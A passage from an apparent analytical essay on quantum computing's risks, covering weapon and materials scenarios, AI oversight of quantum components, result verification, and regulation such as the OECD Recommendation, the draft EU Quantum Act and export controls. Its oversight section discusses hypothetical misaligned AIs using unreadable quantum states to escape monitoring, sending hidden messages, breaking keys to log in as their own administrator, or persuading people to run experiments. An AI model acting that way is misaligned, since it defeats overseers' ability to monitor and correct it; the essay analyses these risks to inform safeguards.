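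His reply about extinction is reasonable, but giving a risk extra weight doesn't show that simulation increases it. Each of the three scenarios also has a weak step.

### What a weapon-maker lacks

Not knowing a molecule's exact energy rarely prevents someone from making a weapon. Scientists have already found dangerous substances and pathogens without quantum computers. An attacker still needs materials, equipment, skilled people and a way to test the result. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make chemical and biological weapons that others had developed long before. It had trained scientists, its own buildings and a great deal of money. Its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, and its chemical attacks killed about 20 people, far fewer than it intended. More accurate simulations of molecules would not have solved its problems with producing and delivering the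 weapons.

A molecule's energy is also a poor guide to how poisonous it is, which depends on how a whole body absorbs it, breaks it down and reacts to it. AI models learn to predict this from the results of earlier tests. In 2022, researchers at the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported a test of how easily somebody could misuse their drug-discovery AI. On an ordinary server, it proposed 40,000 possibly dangerous molecules in under six hours. Nobody made any of them, so we don't know how many would have worked. But if the main obstacle to making a chemical weapon were thinking of a molecule to use, ordinary AI would already have removed much of it.

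Schiffer's argument is stronger for a government weapons programme, which may have the laboratories and staff that a sect lacks. More accurate calculations might let it do fewer experiments. But it would also have supercomputers, and it could test a substance instead of simulating it.

### From molecules to proteins and cells

The second scenario needs simulation to work for living things, which are far larger than FeMoco. A useful test case is predicting how strongly a drug attaches to a protein. Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, explains that simple approximations usually give accurate enough energies here. But the protein, the drug and the surrounding water keep moving, so a program has to calculate the energy about 100 million times. To finish in a day, each calculation can take only roughly a millisecond. At 1.1 hours each, the fastest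 time in the table, a quantum computer would need about 12,500 years.

Memory is also a problem. The larger FeMoco model uses 152 qubits to describe the outer electrons of 22 atoms, or about seven per atom. At that ratio, a system of 12,635 atoms would need about 87,000 logical qubits just to hold its state.

In 2026, a team from Cleveland Clinic, the Japanese institute RIKEN and IBM simulated a protein in water with 12,635 atoms. The Quantum Insider's *Cleveland Clinic, RIKEN and IBM Team Advance to Finals* presents it as one of the largest biologically meaningful molecules ever modelled with quantum computers. PostQuantum reports that the quantum processors worked on at most 94 qubits at a time and that two classical supercomputers did most of the computation. The team's way of dividing up the problem is impressive, but the result gives no sign that a quantum computer could simulate a whole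 virus, let alone predict how contagious it would be, which depends on cells, immune systems and how people behave.

Models trained on ordinary data have already gone much further in biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured. Such models are weakest where data are scarce, for example on metal clusters with many unpaired electrons, and quantum computers could help by supplying data there. A machine that takes 1.1 hours per energy could produce 1,000 very accurate examples in 46 days, and an AI model trained on them could then make predictions in milliseconds. This is the most realistic form of the risk, because anybody with a copy of the model could use it without a quantum computer. But the model would improve predictions only about particular kinds of chemistry, and its users would still need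 a laboratory.

### Medicines, vaccines and climate

The same limits apply to Schiffer's counter-arguments. *Can Quantum Computation be used to mitigate existential risk?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a forecast that quantum computers could cut drug discovery from 15 years to months or weeks. That is very unlikely, since most stages of drug development involve no quantum mechanics. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, then needed about eleven months for testing and approval. In a reply to the post, a doctoral student in quantum computing wrote that useful quantum computers and advanced AI may arrive at about the same time, which would make it harder for quantum computers to matter.

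The usual hope for the climate is a cheaper way to make fertiliser by imitating nitrogenase, the enzyme that contains FeMoco. Chan calculates that bacteria use about 24 gigajoules to make a tonne of ammonia, not counting the energy needed to maintain the enzyme. An efficient factory uses about 26. Understanding the enzyme could still lead to better catalysts, but that requires a full account of the reaction, and FeMoco's ground-state energy is only a starting point. Another hope is ruthenium catalysts that convert carbon dioxide, but ordinary computers were cheaper than quantum computers for all three ruthenium models that Koh and colleagues examined.

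### A misaligned AI in the cloud

Access to a quantum computer would not give a misaligned AI the materials or the laboratory that a human attacker lacks. The computer would also be expensive and conspicuous to use. At $7,000 an hour, the 1.4-day FeMoco run would cost about $230,000 to calculate a single energy, on one of very few machines and possibly under special access rules. GPUs are cheaper, far more plentiful and better at most of the AI's other work.

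The scenario would be more serious if automated laboratories let an AI make and test substances without human staff. The laboratory would then be a more dangerous tool than the quantum computer, and a better place for safeguards. Schiffer notes that a misaligned AI could already pay or persuade people to do experiments for it.

### Faster research and better AI chips

His general argument is harder to refute, because it doesn't depend on any particular weapon. Faster research probably brings new dangers sooner, but how much simulation would speed up research depends on how much of the work is calculation. If calculation takes a tenth of the time needed to develop a new material, making it instantaneous shortens the project by only a tenth. Ordinary AI already helps with writing, programming and design in almost every field, so the same argument applies to it sooner and more strongly than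 to quantum simulation.

Better materials would strengthen AI most directly by improving computer chips. A new conductor, insulator or memory material could make GPUs faster or reduce the power they use. If it cut their power use by a fifth, a data centre with a fixed electricity supply could run 25% more of them. Unlike a quantum algorithm, better chips would speed up nearly everything an AI developer does.

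It is uncertain how much quantum simulation would help to find such materials. *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry* (2025) used classical processors to run an algorithm meant for quantum computers on light-emitting compounds of iridium and platinum. The results matched experiments better than those of the leading classical methods. The paper concluded that classical computers can handle such compounds in calculations of up to about 200 logical qubits, the size of IBM's planned Starling. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures would be more valuable, because they carry current without resistance. Chan thinks precise predictions of those temperatures are still a long way off, partly because the calculations must also include vibrations and heat.

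A promising material then has to work in mass production. Engineers spent about a decade on hafnium-based insulators before Intel put them into its processors in 2007. A material that a quantum computer helped to find in the 2030s would probably reach AI chips over several product generations, and the chips would come from manufacturers that governments already watch. The material could add to AI's capabilities over time, but it would not cause a sudden compute overhang.

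## Oversight and regulation of AI that uses quantum computers

A quantum computer could make an AI system harder to supervise without making it more capable. A supervisor can pause an ordinary program, copy its memory and read the copy. That doesn't work with a quantum state, because measurement destroys the superposition. In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) concluded that this mostly would not undermine work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

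### Three rules of thumb

Sevilla and Moreno reduced quantum computing to three rules:

- **Speed-up.** A quantum computer makes some calculations faster, usually quadratically and sometimes exponentially, but never by more than that.
- **Obfuscation.** Nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it is running.
- **Isolation.** A quantum computer can't affect the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

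Safety researchers can treat a quantum computer as a faster black box, because an ordinary computer can imitate any quantum computer if it has exponentially more time. An AI design that is safe with any amount of ordinary computing is therefore also safe with a quantum computer. Sevilla and Moreno called work on such designs "incentive design", as opposed to "active oversight", in which people monitor a running system and interrupt it if something looks wrong. Most alignment research at the time was incentive design, so they expected quantum computing to have little effect on the field.

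Sevilla and Moreno also expected quantum computing to bring a compute overhang but no comparable jump in understanding. In computer chess, Claude Shannon stated the problem exactly in 1950, and a program beat the world champion in 1997. Quantum computing had helped with the later stages of such work, by providing faster methods for problems that were already defined. Factoring, for example, was an old problem when Shor found his algorithm. Sevilla and Moreno thought alignment was still at the first stage, because researchers had not agreed on a definition of the problem and a faster computer would not provide one.

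The overhang remains a minor concern. Extra computing power might let developers build AI by brute-force search instead of careful design, and the resulting systems could be harder to understand.

### Which of these premises still hold?

The speed-up rule is still correct, but "faster black box" overstates how much quantum computers help. No known quantum algorithm speeds up the training of large models in practice, and the speed-up for brute-force search is too small to make up for slow quantum hardware. There is therefore no known way that the overhang Sevilla and Moreno feared could affect AI training.

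Their account of alignment research is more out of date. Much of the field now trains and tests real models without first agreeing on a definition of the problem. That work needs GPUs, so quantum computers are no more useful for it than they were for the theoretical work.

They also set too strict a standard when they wrote that a design isn't really safe if it relies on the AI never getting exponentially more computing power. That standard is sensible for an AI's goals, but many everyday safeguards, including passwords and digital signatures, rely on limited computing power. A system that could break elliptic-curve keys could log in as its own administrator. Post-quantum cryptography fixes this without any change to the AI.

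The obfuscation rule matters more than it did in 2019, because developers now rely heavily on active oversight. They screen what models read and write, use other programs to check a model's written reasoning, and study the numbers inside the network. A quantum component would leave a gap in this monitoring. Reconstructing an arbitrary state of 50 qubits would require an overseer to repeat the calculation at least 10¹⁵ times, which would take more than 30,000 years at a thousand runs a second. An unreadable state is also normal for a quantum computer, so it would not by itself indicate a problem.

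The gap would be fairly narrow, however. Gaspar and Hanai (2026), in *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, expect quantum computers to work alongside existing AI systems rather than replace them. In that case, the model's weights, its reasoning and its decision to use a quantum computer would remain on ordinary chips, where overseers can copy them. The quantum program is an ordinary list of operations, and its input and output are ordinary data, so overseers could read them all. They could also simulate the program if it used few enough qubits. Monitoring would be much harder if the AI itself ran as one long quantum computation, but nobody knows how to build such a system or has shown that it would be useful.

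Sevilla and Moreno also suggested a way to monitor a quantum computation from inside. The programmer adds an extra qubit that changes to 1 in any part of the superposition where a forbidden condition occurs. If that part has a probability of one in a million, detecting it by measuring the extra qubit would take about a million runs. A quantum algorithm called amplitude estimation would need only about a thousand rounds. Both approaches require someone to write the forbidden condition as an exact test, which is often the hardest part of monitoring ordinary AI too.

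Sevilla and Moreno explain why the isolation rule isn't a safety barrier. Physics doesn't prevent a program from sending a message, and a program that sends one loses only the part of its superposition that the message reveals. An overseer can't use this loss to detect messages, because measuring the state to look for it causes the same loss. Cloud quantum computers also send their results to ordinary computers after every run, so they are never isolated for long.

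Overseers might gain an advantage if they had quantum computers and the AI did not. Sevilla and Moreno proposed using this advantage to check an AI's behaviour, or to design a reward that the AI could not work out how to cheat. However, they doubted that anyone could reliably keep the AI away from quantum hardware. A more immediate obstacle is the time a quantum search would take to find inputs that make a large model misbehave. The search would have to run the model inside the quantum computer, where a single query would take years at the speeds assumed earlier.

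### How an ordinary computer can check a quantum one

People can check the result of a quantum computation even though they can't watch it. Checking is easy for factoring, because anyone can multiply the factors, but much harder for a calculation that no ordinary computer can repeat. In 2018 the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev found a way to check any quantum computation without trusting the machine or its owner.

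The central idea is a scrambling function that gives the same output for exactly two inputs, one beginning with 0 and the other with 1. Only the user has the secret key that reveals which inputs form a pair. In a toy version with three-bit inputs, 010 and 111 both give the output "green":

1. The quantum computer puts all eight inputs into a superposition, calculates the output and measures it. Suppose it reports "green". It now holds an equal superposition of 010 and 111.
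2. The user tosses a coin. On heads, the user asks for an input that gives "green". The computer measures its qubits and returns 010 or 111.
3. On tails, the user asks the computer to make the two parts interfere before measuring. The amplitudes cancel for every string whose first and third bits differ, so the computer returns 000, 010, 101 or 111. The user knows that 010 and 111 differ in their first and third bits, and can therefore check the reply.

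An ordinary computer could pass the first test by choosing 010 and then calculating "green". But it wouldn't have the other input, so on tails it would have to guess and would be wrong half the time. (With only eight inputs it could try them all, but a real function has far too many.) If an ordinary program could pass both tests, the user could save a copy of it, ask one question, restore the copy and ask the other. The two replies together would reveal information the function hides. A quantum computer can pass both tests without revealing that information, because the first measurement destroys the state and nobody can restore it.

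In Mahadev's method, a qubit from the real calculation replaces the first bit. The computer must report an output before it receives the user's question, so it can't prepare a different false answer for each possible question. The user then uses the key to convert the replies into reliable measurement results.

To prove that a whole calculation is correct, the quantum computer prepares a superposition of all its steps. If the final answer is false, at least one step is wrong or doesn't follow from the one before. The user can find the fault by measuring a few randomly chosen qubits and repeating this often enough.

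The method assumes that even a quantum computer can't solve certain lattice problems, which belong to the same family as those behind the new encryption standards. The method also needs many extra qubits. Daiwei Zhu and colleagues ran small tests of this general kind on trapped ions in 2023, but checking a long calculation would take a far larger machine.

The method can show that a quantum computer ran the program it received and returned a correct answer, though not that the program was harmless. A regulator could use it to check a laboratory's claimed result but would need another way to judge the calculation's purpose.

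### Is quantum computing more dangerous than AI?

In a 2022 *Foreign Policy* article, *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence*, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa and the legal scholar Mauritz Kop argued that AI was still crude but was already doing harm through surveillance, deepfakes and autonomous weapons because governments had failed to regulate it. They warned that quantum computing would be even more powerful, especially in combination with AI. They called for rules before quantum computing spread, and for tight protection of patents and trade secrets, as in the Cold War.

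There is a good argument for early regulation of AI that uses quantum computers. Rules are easier to introduce before companies and governments depend on a technology, and the slow replacement of vulnerable encryption shows the problems caused by starting late. Code-breaking is also a serious danger.

But they explained that danger incorrectly, writing that quantum computers might try combinations fast enough to crack encryption "by brute force almost instantaneously". Shor's algorithm doesn't try combinations, and it works only on problems with a hidden period. This mistake makes the danger seem to extend to every hard problem, and much of their case that quantum computing is the greater threat depends on that.

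The Next Web's *Counterpoint* (2022) replied that AI is far more dangerous than quantum computing because anyone with internet access can learn to build and deploy a model, while a quantum computer costs millions or even billions. It accepted that some regulation is needed but opposed Cold War-style controls, arguing that physics is not a military secret.

The reply's conclusion is the better one, though its argument about cost is incomplete. An attacker can rent a quantum computer instead of building one, and a government that can afford its own machine needs nobody's permission. A single code-breaking machine could also harm people in every country. The stronger evidence for the reply is that AI already does useful and harmful work on ordinary hardware, and that in 2026 it found weaknesses in current cryptography. The reply's hope that quantum computers would end AI's dependence on huge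 amounts of data and rows of GPUs was too optimistic.

### The "quantum event horizon"

Kop later broadened the warning into an argument about control. *Quantum Event Horizon*, an undated post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, predicts that AI agents will become "quantum-AI agents" within three to five years. Their internal states would then be so opaque that people could no longer foresee or correct their actions, much as nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon.

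The post proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It also calls for "quantum-resistant constitutional AI", meaning an AI trained to follow written principles so precise that even a quantum computer could not find loopholes in them.

The argument is partly sound, since overseers can't read a large quantum state. But its timetable has little support, because nobody has an algorithm that would make an AI agent more capable on the quantum computers that companies plan for the next few years. The post also says that no human can follow trillions of operations per second. That is already true of AI running on GPUs, whereas an early error-corrected quantum computer would perform only thousands per second. A search for loopholes would be slow for the same reason as a search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

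The post also suggests a kill switch that would force the quantum processor into an ordinary state. Operators hardly need a new mechanism for this, because quantum states are fragile and hard to maintain, and switching off the control pulses would soon end any calculation. However, this would stop only the quantum part, and the agent's weights and plans would still be on ordinary computers.

The proposed agency is more practical than the reasoning behind it. Large quantum computers depend on specialised refrigerators or lasers, so inspectors could count them much more easily than copies of an AI model. Inspectors would still need access to records of which programs had run, because the same machine can design a catalyst or break an encryption key.

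### Who gets to use the machines?

Most users reach quantum computers through the cloud, which gives the operator a chance to refuse dangerous work. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026) describes discussions about a shared machine at SURF, which provides computing to Dutch universities. Participants worried about enforcing any rules on its use, since observing a quantum algorithm while it runs disturbs it. Some thought it too paternalistic to make users submit their code for inspection. They suggested asking users instead for a detailed plan of their intended work, which would at least make misuse take more work.

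A user's written plan is a weak safeguard, because a dishonest user can write a false one. But a cloud quantum computer can't run a program it hasn't received, so its operator can keep a record of every program without disturbing any calculation. Working out a program's purpose from its operations may be difficult, but dangerous programs would stand out because they take so long to run. A machine that needs days to break one key has time for few jobs of that size, so the operator could have an expert review them all. Since attackers can split a calculation into shorter runs, the operator should also review each customer's jobs together.

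Cryptographers have designed methods that let customers hide a calculation from the operator of the computer that runs it. These methods would protect trade secrets but also prevent operators from reviewing the calculation, so operators would have to decide which customers to trust with them.

The number of quantum computing customers is probably still small enough to oversee. Gruppo TIM's *Building business readiness for Quantum Computing* (2026) cites an OECD estimate that worldwide quantum computing revenue was only $650 million to $750 million in 2024.

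The same scarcity concentrates power, because whoever owns the hardware has a say in who can compute with it, as *Foundations for a Lens of Quantum Governance* (2026) points out. Access rules restrain customers but not the owner, which might be an intelligence agency. Scarcity also excludes people with good uses for the machines. UNESCO's *One in three researchers have no access to quantum research facilities* (2026) describes a stark divide between the Global North and South. *Exploring fair access to quantum computing* (2026) recommends involving everyone affected in decisions about allocating computing time in Europe. That could make the decisions fairer, but a committee that judges scientific merit also needs someone who can recognise a code-breaking program.

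### The OECD Recommendation

Governments have so far put more effort into promoting quantum technology than into restricting it. According to the OECD, they committed about $55.7 billion to it between 2013 and October 2025. By November 2025, 18 OECD member countries and the European Union had formal quantum strategies.

In May 2026 the OECD's council adopted a Recommendation on Quantum Technologies, which ministers welcomed (OECD, 2026). Business at OECD, which represents companies, calls the recommendation the first international standard for the responsible development and trusted use of these technologies. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it also addresses malicious use and other risks to society.

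OECD recommendations aren't legally binding, so this one can't stop a company from selling access to a dangerous customer. It is useful because it gives governments shared principles on which to base their own laws. The OECD's 2019 AI principles had some influence of this kind, including on how governments define an AI system.

### The draft Quantum Act

The European Commission proposed a Quantum Act on 25 November 2026. The Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* lists its three pillars as research, bringing the technology into use, and the security of systems and supplies. The third includes preparing for post-quantum cryptography. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the proposal, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026).

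The draft EU Quantum Act is mainly industrial policy. Stanciuc (2026), in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*, reports that European quantum start-ups raised about €1.1 billion from private investors in 2025, while their US rivals raised €7 billion. The Commission wants to narrow this gap by steering public contracts to European companies. In Stanciuc's account, public bodies could buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control, or from approved partners in countries that have an agreement with the EU. The proposal sets aside no money for research or companies and leaves that funding to the EU's next long-term budget.

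*Tech-Souveränität* ("Tech sovereignty"; Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments from Germany's Science Media Center, describes the buying rule more narrowly, as applying to selected strategic projects and allowing companies outside EU control to take part if they meet strict conditions. The collection also notes that the draft, unlike the EU's AI Act, contains hardly any rules on standards, safety or forbidden practices. Matthias Kettemann, a law professor at the University of Innsbruck, thinks the Commission missed a chance to set out ethical principles while the technology is still taking shape. He says society only partly managed to deal with the consequences of social media and AI early.

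Kettemann is right that rules are easier to build in early, but lawmakers would struggle to write a useful list of forbidden practices now because most applications are still hypothetical. A duty to identify customers and keep records of large jobs would be easier to justify, since it doesn't depend on predicting which applications will be dangerous. This could start with the draft's shared infrastructure. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's public supercomputers, would manage the new programme and could make such records a condition of using the machines it funds.

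### Export controls

Export controls are the most direct legal limits on quantum hardware so far. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export quantum computers above certain thresholds, which combine the number of physical qubits with the error rate. A computer with 34 qubits needs a licence only if its errors are very rare, while one with 2,000 needs a licence whatever its error rate. Using both measures is better than counting qubits alone, but it doesn't measure how long a calculation the machine can complete, which matters most for code-breaking.

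The EU added quantum computers to its own list of controlled goods in 2025, and its industry now wants faster licensing. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a request from the industry group QuIC to include South Korea in EU001, a general authorisation that lets companies ship many controlled goods to close partners without an individual licence. Ivezic notes that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take. QuIC's complaint may well be justified, but without such data nobody can tell how much the controls slow trade.

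A foreign customer that can't import a machine because of export controls may still be able to rent time on it, so cloud operators need separate rules. A foreign investor might also try to buy the company that makes the machine. EU law covers such takeovers through separate checks on foreign investment, but the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Quantum act* (2026) found that these checks and the export controls do not consistently cover the same technologies.

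### Separate rules for AI and quantum computing

SIPRI found in December 2026 that governments treat AI and quantum computing as parallel priorities, with separate policies and largely separate groups of experts. AI has binding laws, national institutes that test advanced models, and many international initiatives. Quantum computing seldom has its own rules and usually falls under broader policies on quantum technology. Official documents that mention the two together mostly treat them as valuable technologies to protect from rivals. SIPRI thinks this leaves no one clearly responsible for risks that arise from combining the two.

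The separation does little harm to AI oversight because quantum computers don't yet make AI systems more capable. It matters more for cryptography, where people who test AI models may learn about a threat before the people responsible for replacing the encryption. The US warnings of December 2026 were possible because the AI companies chose to tell the government what they had found.

AI laws generally apply to a system whatever hardware it runs on, so they would also cover an AI with access to a quantum computer. One threshold in the EU's AI Act would need attention if quantum training ever became practical. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model needs the strictest supervision if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of an ordinary computer. With the quadratic speed-up that Wakeham assumed for GPT-4, training would take about a trillionth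 as many steps, and the model might appear to need less supervision. The Commission could close this gap without a new law, because it can already adjust the threshold and consider other evidence of a model's capabilities.
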